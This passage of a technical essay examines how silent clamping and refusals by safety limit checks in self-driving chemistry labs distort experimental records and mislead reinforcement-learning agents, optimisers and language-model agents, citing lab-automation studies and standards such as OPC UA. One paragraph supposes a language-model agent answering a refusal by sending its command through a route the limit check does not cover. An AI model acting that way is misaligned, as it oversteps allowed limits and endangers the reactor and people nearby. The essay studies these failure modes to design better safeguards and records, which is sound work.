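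Clamping a dosing rate down also reduces accumulation, provided the temperature stays the same and the pump still delivers the full volume. With two pumps, the software can preserve the ratio by reducing both rates by the same percentage. In the flow example, it would set the pumps to 3.33 and 5 mL/min instead of 4 and 5 mL/min. The mixture would still spend 20% longer in the reactor, which matters if the reaction is incomplete when the mixture leaves.

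Sometimes a process needs a fixed upper limit on heating. In another accident that ESCIS describes, a reactor's stirrer sat too high to touch the liquid, so two reagents formed separate layers. The thermometer was in the colder layer, and the control system responded by fully opening the supply of 150 °C steam, although the planned reaction temperature was 110 °C. The layers eventually mixed, reacted and decomposed. ESCIS concludes that physically limiting the heating temperature would at least have prevented the steam from contributing to the runaway. Such a limit would not have mixed the layers, so the unreacted material would have remained.

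## What a clamped command does to the experimental record

A clamp that does no harm in the reactor can still put a false temperature in the data. Suppose the agent requests 110 °C, a silent clamp sets the heater to 80 °C, and the reaction gives a yield of 65%. If the software saves the requested temperature with the result, the dataset will wrongly list the 65% yield under 110 °C.

### How a request becomes a recorded condition

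A clamped command can leave the wrong temperature in the record even if nobody makes a mistake. The agent's software already has the temperature it requested, and because the driver reports success, nothing prompts the software to save the clamped value instead.

In the database that Ren and colleagues designed for PUDA, the system logs the parameters the agent sent, the instrument's reply, and an identifier for the run. For the clamped run, the logged parameters would include 110 °C. The log would contain 80 °C only if the driver's developer had made the driver return the setpoint. The yield goes into a table of measurements, which the run identifier and timestamps link to the command. A program that joined the two tables would pair the 65% yield with 110 °C.

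PUDA can also calculate a hash, a short code derived from a project's recorded data that changes if anyone later alters a protocol, run or measurement. The hash would show that nobody had altered the 110 °C entry, but not that the entry was wrong from the start.

Requested values can also enter a dataset through a planning spreadsheet. *The Open Reaction Database* (Kearnes, Maser and colleagues, 2021) describes a public collection of organic reactions, intended partly for training machine-learning models. A chemist can write one reaction as a template and use a spreadsheet with a row for each reaction to expand it into hundreds or thousands of records. If the spreadsheet lists the planned conditions, every run whose temperature was silently clamped enters the database with the planned temperature instead of the clamped one.

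### Joining a sensor log to the run

The reactor's thermometer would have read 80 °C throughout the reaction, but those readings can correct the dataset only if someone links them to the run. Ren and colleagues observe that automated laboratories often keep device commands, machine state and measurements in separate systems with no shared identifiers. PUDA provides shared identifiers, but it retains only selected events and otherwise exposes the latest machine state, so last week's temperatures still exist only if the laboratory chose to keep them.

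To match the thermometer log to the runs by hand, a chemist needs to know which thermometer was in which reactor, when the reaction started and ended, and whether the clocks agree. If the runs started an hour apart and the thermometer's computer was an hour slow because nobody had changed it to summer time, the chemist would match each yield to the temperature of the following run. PUDA timestamps its messages in UTC, which does not change with the seasons, but a separate thermometer log may not use UTC.

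The chemist also has to summarize many readings as one temperature. If the reactor heats steadily from 25 to 80 °C over 20 minutes and then stays at 80 °C for 30 minutes, the average is 69 °C with the heating period included and 80 °C without it.

Even with a correct join, a reader cannot tell whether a clamp, a weak heater or a loose thermometer caused the reading of 80 °C, so the record must also include the applied setpoint.

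### A yield curve fitted to the wrong temperatures

Suppose an agent is measuring how a reaction's yield depends on temperature. It requests six temperatures from 60 to 110 °C, in steps of 10, and a silent clamp holds the reactor to 80 °C. The true yield, in percent, is:

y(T) = 90 − 0.01(T − 130)²

The other conditions stay the same, and the yield measurements contain no error.

| Requested temperature | Applied temperature | Measured yield | True yield at the requested temperature |
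|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 60 °C | 41% | 41% |
| 70 °C | 70 °C | 54% | 54% |
| 80 °C | 80 °C | 65% | 65% |
| 90 °C | 80 °C | 65% | 74% |
| 100 °C | 80 °C | 65% | 81% |
| 110 °C | 80 °C | 65% | 86% |

If a program fits a quadratic curve to the requested temperatures and measured yields, the curve peaks at a yield of about 67% near 96 °C. The true peak is 90% at 130 °C. At 110 °C, the fitted curve gives about 64% instead of 86%.

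The fit also looks good. It comes within 3 percentage points of every measured yield and accounts for about 97% of their variation. A chemist might notice that the yield stops rising exactly at the reactor's limit, but real yields also level off, for example when a reaction has used up its starting material.

Because the false curve shows no gain in yield from the extra heat, the laboratory could wrongly reject a seal that tolerates 110 °C. The true yield at 110 °C is 21 points higher than at 80 °C.

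Fitting the yields against the applied temperatures instead gives the true curve exactly, with its peak at 130 °C, because three different temperatures are enough to determine a quadratic and the yields in this example contain no error. In a real experiment, measurement error would make the fitted peak much less reliable, because the peak lies 50 °C beyond the hottest run. If the yield at 70 °C had been 55% instead of 54%, the fitted peak would move to 100 °C. At 53%, the fit would be a straight line with no peak.

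In all three cases, though, the fitted yield is still rising at 80 °C, by 0.8 to 1.2 points per degree. This is a good reason to test higher temperatures in a more heat-resistant reactor, but it does not show which temperature is best.

The requested temperatures also obscure that the last four runs are replicates, repeats of the same experiment that show how much a result varies when the conditions do not change. Suppose the four yields were 64, 66, 65 and 67%. Grouped under the actual temperature of 80 °C, they average 65.5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Listed under the requested temperatures of 80, 90, 100 and 110 °C, they appear to rise by 0.8 points for every 10 °C.

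### Why a clamp differs from an ordinary setting error

No heater holds its setpoint perfectly, and statisticians have models for the resulting errors. In the model that Joseph Berkson described in 1950, an experimenter chooses a setting r and the true value is:

T = r + u

Here u is a random error that averages zero and does not depend on r. An oven set to 80 °C might be at 79 °C in one run and 82 °C in the next. In a 1963 paper, George Box considered what happens to planned experiments when there are such errors in the factor levels, the values at which an experimenter sets each variable.

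Substituting r + u into the yield formula and averaging over the errors gives:

average yield = 90 − 0.01(r − 130)² − 0.01σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of u. If it is 2 °C, the last term lowers the whole curve by 0.04 points and leaves the peak at 130 °C. Individual yields scatter more, but with enough runs across a suitable range, a fit to the requested temperatures would still find the right peak.

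The clamp's error is u = min(r, 80) − r. It is zero for requests up to 80 °C and then −10, −20 and −30 °C for the last three requests. The error is never positive, so it does not average to zero, and the request determines it completely. More data would not correct the fit. If the agent repeated the same six requests a hundred times, the fit would still peak near 96 °C, and the extra runs would make that peak look more certain.

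In Berkson's model the true temperature varies around the setting, whereas a noisy thermometer's readings vary around the true temperature. Random errors in the readings tend to flatten a fitted slope. In the example, a straight line fitted to single readings from each run, with a random error of 2 °C, would be about 6% too shallow on average. Averaging many readings from each run removes most of this effect, but not a constant error in the thermometer. The applied temperature is therefore usually a good choice for the fit if the heater holds its setpoint well, and the measured temperature is needed to confirm that it did.

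### Repairing a dataset after discovering a clamp

A laboratory that discovers a silent clamp can sometimes correct the old data. If the dataset contains the requested temperatures and the limit was always 80 °C, a program can replace every higher value with 80 °C.

Correcting the record later requires knowing the limit in force during each run, and that limit may have changed. About 20 minutes after approving the chromatography campaign that Liu and colleagues describe, a researcher raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record without going through approval. If a laboratory changed a temperature limit this way and kept only the original approval, a later correction would use the wrong limit.

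Other projections are harder to reconstruct than a clamp. When the software changes temperature and dosing rate together, the correction depends on how it weighted the two settings. With a control barrier function, the correction also depends on the reactor's state at the time of the command.

A dataset that contains only applied values gives the right yield curve, but no calculation can recover the original requests, because an entry of 80 °C could have started as a request for 80, 81 or 300 °C. An EPICS analog output record overwrites the request with the clamped number, so it leaves this kind of data unless other software saves the request first.

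### What shared data formats can hold

Kearnes and colleagues say that a record in their database should describe what someone did in the laboratory, not an idealised protocol. The record of the clamped run should therefore give the temperature as 80 °C.

The Open Reaction Database's *Protocol Documentation* describes a temperature section with one setpoint and a list of measurements, each with a time and a type of thermometer, but no separate field for a requested temperature. A laboratory could enter 80 °C as the setpoint and add the sensor readings as measurements. The 110 °C the agent requested could go into a free-text description of the conditions, or be recorded as part of the agent's script in a field for raw automation code. A machine-learning program that reads only the structured fields would miss it in either place.

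The format lets someone enter the requested value as the setpoint. The rules in the Open Reaction Database's *The Schema* require units, reject temperatures below absolute zero and limit percentages to 105. They do not require a temperature measurement or compare measurements with the setpoint. A record with a setpoint of 110 °C would satisfy them whether it had no readings or readings of 80 °C.

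The schema has measurement types for temperature, pressure and electrochemical conditions, but not for stirring or flow rate. If software clamps a pump's flow rate from 6 to 5 mL/min, the structured part of the record can hold only one of those numbers and none of a flow meter's readings.

| Record | Requested value | Applied value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUDA | Command parameters | Only if the driver returns it | Measurements or retained sensor readings |
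| Open Reaction Database, temperature | Free text or automation code | Setpoint | List of timed measurements |
| Open Reaction Database, flow rate | Free text or automation code | Flow rate | Free text |

In EnzymeML, a format for enzyme experiments, a measurement record holds only one number for the reaction temperature, according to PyEnzyme's *Measurement*. Someone has to choose which of the three values to enter, and a later reader cannot tell from the number alone which one it is.

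### Rules for electronic records

Laboratories that make or test medicines also have legal record-keeping duties. In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations took effect in 1997 and covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires. It calls for validation to ensure that systems are accurate, and for audit trails that record when operators create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier entry.

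An audit trail would show that someone had changed a recorded 110 °C to 80 °C the next day, but not that the software had silently clamped the command, because the software writes 110 °C once and nobody alters it afterwards. Part 11's accuracy requirement is more relevant, since a laboratory could hardly defend a system that regularly recorded temperatures its reactor never reached. Still, Part 11 does not specify separate fields for requested, applied and measured values, so a laboratory could comply by recording the applied temperature correctly and discarding the request.

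The European equivalent is Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. Under the 2011 version, computer systems that exchange data should have built-in checks, and manufacturers should consider, based on risk, keeping an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions. Comparing the requested temperature with the setpoint read back from the heater would be one built-in check, though the annex does not mention it. Like Part 11, the annex does not require a three-value record.

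Annex 11 is being revised. The revised annex would strengthen controls on data integrity and audit trails, according to *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (PIC/S, 2025). PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it jointly with the European Commission from July to October 2025. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that the consultation drew a significant number of comments. The Irish medicines regulator still listed the revision as a draft in May 2026 (HPRA, 2026). In September 2026, PIC/S announced a new edition of its guide, which introduced a revised Annex 19, on samples.

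The same consultation covered a new Annex 22, with requirements for selecting, training and testing AI models used in making medicines. PIC/S's summary of the annex covers the models and their oversight but does not mention software that changes a model's commands.

Many self-driving laboratories fall outside these rules. The draft text in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11* applies to computer systems used to manufacture medicines and their active substances. A university laboratory that lets an agent explore new reactions would normally have to set its own standard for what to record.

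### Refusals that leave no trace

A refusal keeps the false temperatures out of the dataset but can leave a gap. If the limit check refuses 90, 100 and 110 °C, the dataset contains three runs, at 60, 70 and 80 °C, all with correct yields. Without a log of the refusals, a later reader cannot tell whether the agent tried to go above 80 °C or considered higher temperatures unpromising. The laboratory also loses evidence that its seal is limiting the research. If the agent answered each refusal by requesting 80 °C, the dataset would contain four runs at that temperature, which would look like deliberate replicates.

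Recording the refused runs as failed experiments would be worse than leaving them out. With yields of 0% entered at 90, 100 and 110 °C, the fitted curve would peak at about 53 °C, colder than any of the runs.

To avoid a similar error with failed measurements, Liu and colleagues instructed the agent in the prompt for the replayed campaigns not to convert invalid or missing values into results. If an injection failed twice, the agent had to report the sample as unmeasurable and exclude it. The paper's table of results from the physical campaign uses one symbol for the two samples without usable data and another for samples in which the instrument detected no product. A dataset could treat a refused run in the same way, recording the requested conditions and "not run" in place of a yield.

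The Open Reaction Database requires every reaction to have inputs and outcomes, so it has no natural place for such an entry. A laboratory could list the refusals in the dataset's free-text description, but a search for reactions at 110 °C would probably not find them.

Whether a refusal is recorded can also depend on when it occurs. According to Ren and colleagues, PUDA stores a protocol and creates a run identifier only after validation, so a protocol that fails validation may never appear among the runs. If the driver refuses a command later, the refusal becomes part of the run's history.

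Liu and colleagues' system logs the agent's requests and their results in order, and the agent cannot alter the log. An exported copy can still be incomplete. After the campaign's last injection, a researcher asked the agent to measure the two failed samples again. The agent resubmitted one, and the instrument's software refused because someone was operating the instrument directly. Liu and colleagues had already exported the log, so their count of 12 refusals omits this one. They plan a single log that covers sample preparation, instrument use, the agent's choices and human interventions.

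A count of refusals would not show which conditions an agent tried to test. Eight of the 12 refusals in the campaign stopped duplicates, such as a request to measure a sample already in the queue. To explain the gap in the yield data, the log would have to include the requested 110 °C, the 80 °C limit that blocked it, the setpoint that stayed in effect, and the run the request belonged to.

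## What the agent learns from a command that was changed

The agent uses each result straight away to choose the next experiment, so a changed command can affect the rest of a campaign before anyone corrects the record. The effect depends on whether the agent is a reinforcement-learning policy, a numerical optimiser or a language model.

### Action aliasing in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent that controls the reactor could request a temperature as its action and receive the yield as its reward. Many of these agents have a policy, which chooses the action, and a critic, which estimates the reward each action will bring. If the critic's estimate rises with temperature, training moves the policy towards hotter requests.

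Suppose a reaction's percentage yield is 90 − 0.05(T − 70)², where T is the temperature in °C. The yield peaks at 90% at 70 °C and is 85% at the instrument's limit of 80 °C. A clamp turns requests for 90, 110 and 300 °C into 80 °C, so all three give 85%. An agent that starts at 110 °C gets the same yield at 105 and 115 °C, so it has no reason to move in either direction. It can discover the better yield at 70 °C only if it happens to request a temperature below 80 °C. If its requests vary randomly around 110 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, about one in 740 will be below 80 °C.

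Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They prove that when many unsafe actions project to the same safe action, an accurate critic gives all of them the same value, so its estimate does not change as an unsafe action moves back toward the safe one. The agent's requests can then drift further above the limit without any change in reward, much as a controller's demand can keep growing when its heater is already at full power (windup).

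### Two places for the filter

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of combining a projection with a learning agent. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the agent gets no information about it. If the agent requests 110 °C and the filter lowers this to 80 °C, the agent learns from its 110 °C request paired with the yield from 80 °C. The critic has to learn from the results that any request above 80 °C has the same effect as a request for 80 °C.

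In the second arrangement, the filter is the last step of the policy. The policy's output is then 80 °C, and the critic judges only safe temperatures, so its estimate does not go flat. However, training still has to adjust the part of the policy that produced 110 °C. To do so, it uses the chain rule:

change in reward per degree requested = (change in reward per degree applied) × (change in applied temperature per degree requested)

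Above the limit, the second factor is zero, because changing the request by a degree leaves the reactor at 80 °C. The product is therefore zero however much the yield depends on temperature. When a limit applies jointly to two settings, projecting the command onto the boundary removes only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary, so the agent can still learn to move along it. At a corner, where the software clamps both settings, the whole signal disappears.

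In principle, the best policy earns the same reward whether the filter is part of the policy or part of the environment. Training is often harder with the filter inside the policy, because the filter's zero derivative enters the chain rule exactly. With the filter in the environment, the gradient comes from a critic that is only approximate, and the critic's errors can leave a slope that the agent can follow.

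Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements in four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each configuration seven times and tested the resulting policies with ten random seeds. The table gives average returns for TD3, an algorithm whose policy always chooses the same action in the same situation. A return is the total reward in a test, and returns closer to zero are better.

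| Simulated task | Filter in the environment | With the best penalty | Filter in the policy | With the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without corrections, putting the filter in the environment worked better than putting it in the policy in every task except the pendulum, where the difference was small. Some training runs with the filter in the policy never converged to a good solution. The two corrected columns show the best of several settings, which gives them an advantage in the comparison, and results varied widely between runs.

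The second algorithm, A2C, has a policy that selects actions partly at random and a critic that estimates the value of the situation instead of the action. The two arrangements train this type of agent in exactly the same way.

### Penalties for exceeding the limit

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. Markgraf and colleagues use the squared distance between the two actions:

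penalty = w × (requested − applied)²

The weight w sets the penalty's strength. If w is 0.01 in the reactor example, the penalty is 9 points of yield for requesting 110 °C and 1 point for requesting 90 °C. The reactor runs at 80 °C in both cases, but the agent now scores higher for requesting 90 °C than 110 °C, and higher still for requesting 80 °C. Markgraf and colleagues also cite earlier studies, including one on a physical quadrotor, in which penalties proportional to the change often worked better than a constant penalty or none.

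This remedy needs both the requested and the applied value, but after a silent clamp the training program has only the requested one. It cannot calculate the distance between them or even subtract a constant penalty, because it has no information that the command was changed.

Choosing w is difficult. With A2C on the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 improved the average return from −177 to −25, while a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. In the obstacle task, every weight made A2C worse. The return fell from −19 without a penalty to −22 with the smallest weight and −56 with the largest, and the average number of interventions rose from 57 to 100. An obstacle always lay between the robot and its goal, so the best safe route passed close to the limits.

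The building task most resembles a laboratory heater, because the agent had to keep the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 °C. With TD3, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the average number of interventions from 17 to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The agent had learned to avoid the filter but did its task less well. A chemistry agent could do the same when the best yield is at the limit. In the earlier example, the yield is 65% at 80 °C, but an agent that stayed at 75 °C to avoid penalties would get about 60%.

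When the filter is inside the policy, a penalty on the reward does not remove the zero from the chain rule. Markgraf and colleagues instead tried adding a training term that pulls the request towards its projection, and training a second critic to predict future penalties. At least one of these methods matched or beat using a penalty with the filter in the environment in every task. They took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as much computing time as training with the filter in the environment.

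### Four ways to record a changed action

Krasowski and colleagues had earlier compared replacement, projection and masking on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods kept the agents within the limits, while agents without protection continued to break them even after their performance levelled off.

On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and needed fewer interventions than projection. In the main comparison, the software replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one, which spreads the agent's experience across the safe set, whereas projection concentrates it on the boundary. Krasowski and colleagues observed that a quadrotor at the boundary often had few safe actions for its next step, so several unsafe requests in a row could leave it with almost none.

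Random replacement is less suitable in a laboratory. If the software replaced 110 °C with 34 °C while a pump was dosing substance B, most of the B would accumulate. Krasowski and colleagues also tested a fixed fail-safe action, which is closer to what a laboratory would use. It gives the same result for every unsafe request in a given situation, yet it was among the best methods they tried when combined with a penalty. This suggests that aliasing does less harm when the agent also learns that the software intervened.

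They also compared four ways of recording a changed action for the agent to learn from. If a clamp lowers 110 °C to 80 °C and the yield is 65%, the four records are:

| Method | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|
| Requested action | 110 °C gave 65% |
| Requested action with a penalty | 110 °C gave 65% minus a penalty |
| Applied action | 80 °C gave 65% |
| Both | 110 °C gave 65% minus a penalty, and 80 °C gave 65% |

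Averaged over the five algorithms on the quadrotor, learning from the requested action with a penalty gave the best results for both projection and replacement. It also outperformed the average for agents trained without protection. When the agents learned from the requested action alone, projection did much worse than replacement. Recording the applied action, alone or as part of "both", improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement.

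The statement "80 °C gave 65%" can make learning worse even though it is true, because some algorithms, called on-policy, assume that their current policy chose every action in the data. PPO, one of the algorithms in the study, is on-policy. If its policy is centred on 110 °C and almost never chooses 80 °C, a batch of results at 80 °C breaks that assumption. Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 can learn from actions that their current policy did not choose.

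In 30 pendulum test episodes with projection, a version of PPO that chooses from a list of actions averaged a reward of −0.52 (zero is best) after learning from applied actions and −0.15 after learning from requested ones. TD3 averaged −0.07 after learning from applied actions. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using a penalty where possible, and learning from applied actions alone only with off-policy algorithms.

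A laboratory thus has reason to keep both the requested and the applied temperature. A chemist needs the applied temperature to fit a yield curve, while an on-policy agent needs its original request and some sign that the software changed it.

Neither study used a laboratory, and neither tested a refusal that leaves the previous setting in force. Krasowski and colleagues also trained on the quadrotor for 200,000 steps, far more than most experiments allow. At one hour per reaction, that would take about 23 years, so a chemistry agent of this kind would have to learn mostly in simulation. If the simulator lacked the laboratory's limit check, the agent could learn to expect results from 110 °C that the real reactor will never produce.

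### How an optimiser repeats the same experiment

Bayesian optimisation is better suited to slow or expensive experiments because it tries to find a good result in few attempts. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any setting, this model gives a predicted result and a measure of uncertainty. An acquisition function turns the two numbers into a score, and the optimiser requests the setting with the highest score. One common score is expected improvement:

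EI(r) = the average of max(0, y(r) − best result so far)

Here y(r) is the uncertain result at setting r. A setting can score well because the model predicts a good result there, or because the prediction is so uncertain that a good result is still possible.

Suppose an optimiser can request temperatures from 60 to 110 °C and has measured yields of 41, 54 and 65% at 60, 70 and 80 °C, without error. Before any measurements, its model's prior for the yield at each temperature had a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between yields at temperatures d degrees apart is exp(−d²/450). Expected improvement is highest at about 98 °C. The predicted yield there is only 59%, but its standard deviation is 15 points, so a yield above the current best of 65% is quite possible.

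If the command is clamped to 80 °C, the experiment gives 65% again. What the agent learns from this depends on which temperature the laboratory's software saves with the result.

| Treatment of the result | Next request | Temperature of the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Saved under 80 °C, with the search range still 60 to 110 °C | 98 °C | 80 °C |
| Saved under 98 °C | About 89 °C | 80 °C |
| Saved under 80 °C, with the search range cut to 60 to 80 °C | No hotter than 80 °C | As requested |

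In the first row, the optimiser learns nothing new, because it already had an exact result for 80 °C. The uncertainty at 98 °C is unchanged, so 98 °C still has the highest score. The optimiser could keep requesting it until the reagents ran out. Random measurement error would shift the requested temperature slightly but would not end the loop.

In the second row, the optimiser does move on, but its model is now wrong. The model has equal yields at 80 and 98 °C and predicts a peak of about 68% between them. The optimiser requests 89 °C to test that prediction, and the reactor runs at 80 °C for the third time.

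Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato analysed the same two failures for settings that must be whole numbers in *Dealing with Categorical and Integer-valued Variables in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). For example, an optimiser might request 2.6 washing cycles, which the software rounds to 3. If the software saves the result under 3, the score at 2.6 may remain the highest, and the optimiser can get stuck repeating the experiment. They found this approach in Spearmint, a popular program for Bayesian optimisation, and advised against it.

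If the rounding happens inside the function that runs the experiment, the optimiser saves the result under 2.6 and does not get stuck. However, its model treats 2.6 and 3.4 as different experiments, although both mean three cycles. Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato solve this by rounding the numbers before the model compares them:

k′(r, r′) = k(T(r), T(r′))

The function k gives the correlation between the results of two requests, and T rounds each request. Since 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3, the model gives them the same prediction, and one exact measurement removes the uncertainty for both. The paper reports significantly better results than standard methods on artificial and real problems.

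Their paper concerns rounding, but the same method would work for a clamp, with T(r) = min(r, 80). After one run at 80 °C, the model would predict 65% for every higher request, so none of them would offer an expected improvement. The optimiser's software must have the exact rule for changing commands. For a fixed limit on one setting, narrowing the search range is simpler.

### Refusals and known limits in optimisation

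A refusal can also leave an optimiser stuck in a loop. If the limit check refuses 98 °C and the software skips that experiment, the model stays the same and the optimiser requests 98 °C again. The loop uses no reagents, and the repeated errors make it easy to detect, but the campaign makes no progress until someone intervenes. Recording a yield of 0% would break the loop, but this false result could lower the model's predictions for allowed temperatures near the limit.

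Both problems disappear if the optimiser is given the limits before it chooses settings. Gryffin, one of the two planning programs that Hickman and colleagues adapted, works this way. The user supplies a function that classifies any combination of settings as feasible or infeasible, and Gryffin searches for the highest-scoring feasible combination. For example, a chemist might allow temperatures up to 100 °C in water but only 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran, which boils at a lower temperature. Most optimisers at the time would have applied the same range to both solvents.

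Gryffin can search in two ways. The first draws random combinations, discards the infeasible ones, and improves the rest in small steps, stopping when a step would leave the feasible region. The second is a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidates over several generations. If a new candidate is infeasible, the algorithm moves it to the boundary of the feasible region.

This is a kind of projection, but Gryffin does it while planning, so the score, the request and the applied settings all refer to the same conditions. If the limit check does the projection instead, it changes the settings after the optimiser has chosen them, and the score no longer applies to the experiment that will run.

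Limits also affect how densely the experiments cover the search space. Gryffin's model adjusts its sensitivity according to the density of the data, which it calculates by dividing the number of experiments by the feasible share of the space. If only 60 to 80 °C is feasible in a range from 60 to 110 °C, six experiments are as dense as 15 spread over the full range. Without this adjustment, the model could smooth over real differences between nearby results.

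Hickman and colleagues distinguish these known limits from unknown ones, which an optimiser can discover only by experiment. A limit in a heater's firmware is unknown to an optimiser if nobody has entered it into the planning software. A refusal at 98 °C shows that the limit is below 98 °C, and a program designed to learn from failures could use that. A silent clamp looks like a successful experiment, so even that program would have no failure to learn from.

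### How a false "success" enters a language model's plans

A language-model agent usually records a campaign as text: its requests, the instruments' replies, and its own notes. If an instrument silently clamps a request for 110 °C to 80 °C and replies "success", this record would list the 65% yield obtained at 80 °C as the yield at 110 °C. The agent already has the same yield recorded for 80 °C, so it would conclude that raising the temperature from 80 °C to 110 °C doesn't affect the yield.

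The agent can base later decisions on that conclusion. It might stop varying the temperature and compare five catalysts at 110 °C. All five runs would take place at 80 °C, and the agent would record five more yields as results for 110 °C. The comparison would be valid only for 80 °C, so a catalyst that works poorly at 80 °C but very well at 110 °C would come last.

Rereading the notes would not reveal the mistake, because the request, the reply and the notes all agree. An agent like the one in the chromatography campaign, which starts from saved records each time new results arrive, would find 110 °C listed as an established fact. If the notes contain only conclusions, the agent can't even recheck the original reply.

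The final report might then state that the reaction mixture is stable at 110 °C, even though the clamp protected the reactor by keeping it below that temperature. Another laboratory with a more heat-resistant reactor could rely on the report and create a hazard by heating the mixture to a temperature that nobody has tested.

Unlike the other agents, a language model can notice an oddity that nobody programmed it to look for, such as identical yields at four temperatures or a temperature reading that never rises above 80 °C, and then read the setpoint back to investigate. But it can also dismiss the oddity as normal, because yields do level off in real reactions and a reading of 80 °C could mean that the reactor is still heating.

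A refusal avoids the false premise, though the agent can still misinterpret it. If the error contains only a code, the agent may conclude that the heater is broken and stop varying temperature. It may also try to reach 110 °C another way, for example by writing code that sends the command by a route the limit check does not cover.

In the LabEvolver and chromatography studies described earlier, language-model agents adapted after receiving a message that the software had blocked their action. Neither study tested a silent clamp, where the software replaces an out-of-range setting and returns "success", so the results do not show how often an agent would notice one.

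### An experiment on silent clamping

Researchers would need only a simulated reactor to measure this, because the clamp and the reply are both software. The agent would have 12 runs to find the temperature with the highest yield, and would then write a report. Researchers could compare four versions of the limit check: a silent clamp at 80 °C, a reported clamp, a refusal that states the limit, and a refusal that gives only an error code.

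The experiment would also need a control in which the reactor actually reaches 110 °C but the yield stays at 65% above 80 °C. Without it, researchers could not distinguish an agent that detects clamps from one that reports them whenever a yield levels off. If an agent reported a changed setting in 40% of silent-clamp campaigns and in 35% of control campaigns, it would have little ability to detect the change.

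The evidence available to the agent should vary too. In one condition, it would receive only "success" and the yield. In a second, it could ask for the setpoint. In a third, every reply would include the thermometer reading. In the first condition, the silent-clamp version would return the same replies and yields as the control, so no agent could tell them apart, and any improvement has to come from changing the interface. The second would test whether the agent checks the setpoint without being asked, and the third whether it understands a discrepancy when shown one.

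Researchers could score the temperature that the agent assigns to each yield, the number of runs it spends above the limit, and the temperature it recommends in its report. They could also ask the agent whether the software changed any settings, but only after the report, because asking during the campaign would prompt it to check.

With 100 campaigns per condition, the researchers could measure a detection rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. If the agent missed the clamp in all 100, the true detection rate would probably be below 3%. They could then give a second agent the notes from each campaign, but not the original replies, and ask it to plan the next series of experiments. The number of plans that rely on 110 °C would show how often the error passes to the second agent.

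## Reporting the change, and choosing between refusal and clamping

Reporting a clamp lets the agent tell a changed setting from a real levelling-off in yield. Some industrial software has a standard code for reporting a clamp, although the code may not reach the agent.

### The "clamped" status in OPC UA

When a program writes a value through OPC UA, the server replies with a 32-bit status code. The top two bits give the severity (good, uncertain or bad), and other bits identify the specific result. A clamped write returns Good_Clamped, which the OPC Foundation's *StatusCode* defines as "The value written was accepted but was clamped." A refused write can return Bad_OutOfRange.

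According to OPC Labs' *GoodClamped Field*, the clamped code is 0x00300000. Both severity bits are zero, as they are for an ordinary success, so a driver that checks only the severity would return "success" for the clamped 110 °C request. The OPC Foundation recommends "uncertain" codes when a server could not complete an operation as requested but the operation did not fail entirely. The standard classes a clamp as "good", although it seems to fit that description.

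The code also leaves out the applied value and the limit. The client, the program that sent the command, has to read the setpoint back to find out that it is now 80 °C. A server can attach two limit bits to the value it returns: 01 for a value at its lower limit, 10 for one at its upper limit, 11 for a constant, and 00 for a value that is free to change. The reactor's setpoint would come back as 80 °C with the bits 10. The client would get the same result if it had asked for exactly 80 °C, so it also needs the status of the write to tell whether the server clamped its request. OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* requires servers without limit support to set the bits to 00, the same value that means "free to change".

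A client cannot assume that an OPC UA server clamps out-of-range values. The standard lets a server publish the range it expects in normal operation, called the EURange, but leaves each server to accept, reject or clamp a value outside it. In *InstrumentRange requires additional clarification*, Luth recorded a decision in 2019 that the official conformance tests must allow all three responses. The tests had failed some servers for not rejecting values outside a related range, and a vendor had complained. A moderator on the Prosys OPC forum (2015) explained that the published ranges are only for display and that the application has to enforce them.

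Another system may also sit between the server and the instrument. OPC Foundation's *StatusCodes* includes a "good" code for when a value has reached an intermediate system but the server does not know whether the device received it properly. If the device then clamps the value, the original reply cannot report the change.

Even when the server sends Good_Clamped, it may not reach the person or program that needs it. In *How to Detect OPC UA Foundation success codes*, a thread on the forum of B&R, a maker of industrial controllers, JackLin had given each user role its own range, with clamping outside it, and wanted a pop-up telling users why their number had changed. Another member doubted that the display software had this information, because the OPC UA server did the clamping. The solution was to connect the input box to the server's limits so that users could not enter an out-of-range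 number, which JackLin preferred to the pop-up.

Other software reports more. AVEVA's *Communication driver error messages* lists a message with the item's name, the value the driver received and the value it is writing instead. In MagScope, a microscope-control program, the focus-motor code issues a warning with the requested position, the clipped position and both limits. But the warning is issued in the process that runs the motor, so the program that sent the command doesn't get it unless it is forwarded. MagScope's saved data contain the clipped target and the current position, but not the requested position.

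For the reactor, a full report would give the requested temperature (110 °C), the setpoint read back from the heater (80 °C), and the reason for the change (the seal limit). That would keep the data correct, but by the time the agent reads the report, the pump may already be dosing B too fast for the cooler reactor.

### Changes too small to matter

A limit check that reports or refuses every tiny difference would produce many useless messages. If the heater accepts steps of 0.1 °C and a calculation gives 80.04 °C, the heater could not have held that temperature. Setting it to 80.0 °C and returning that number is enough.

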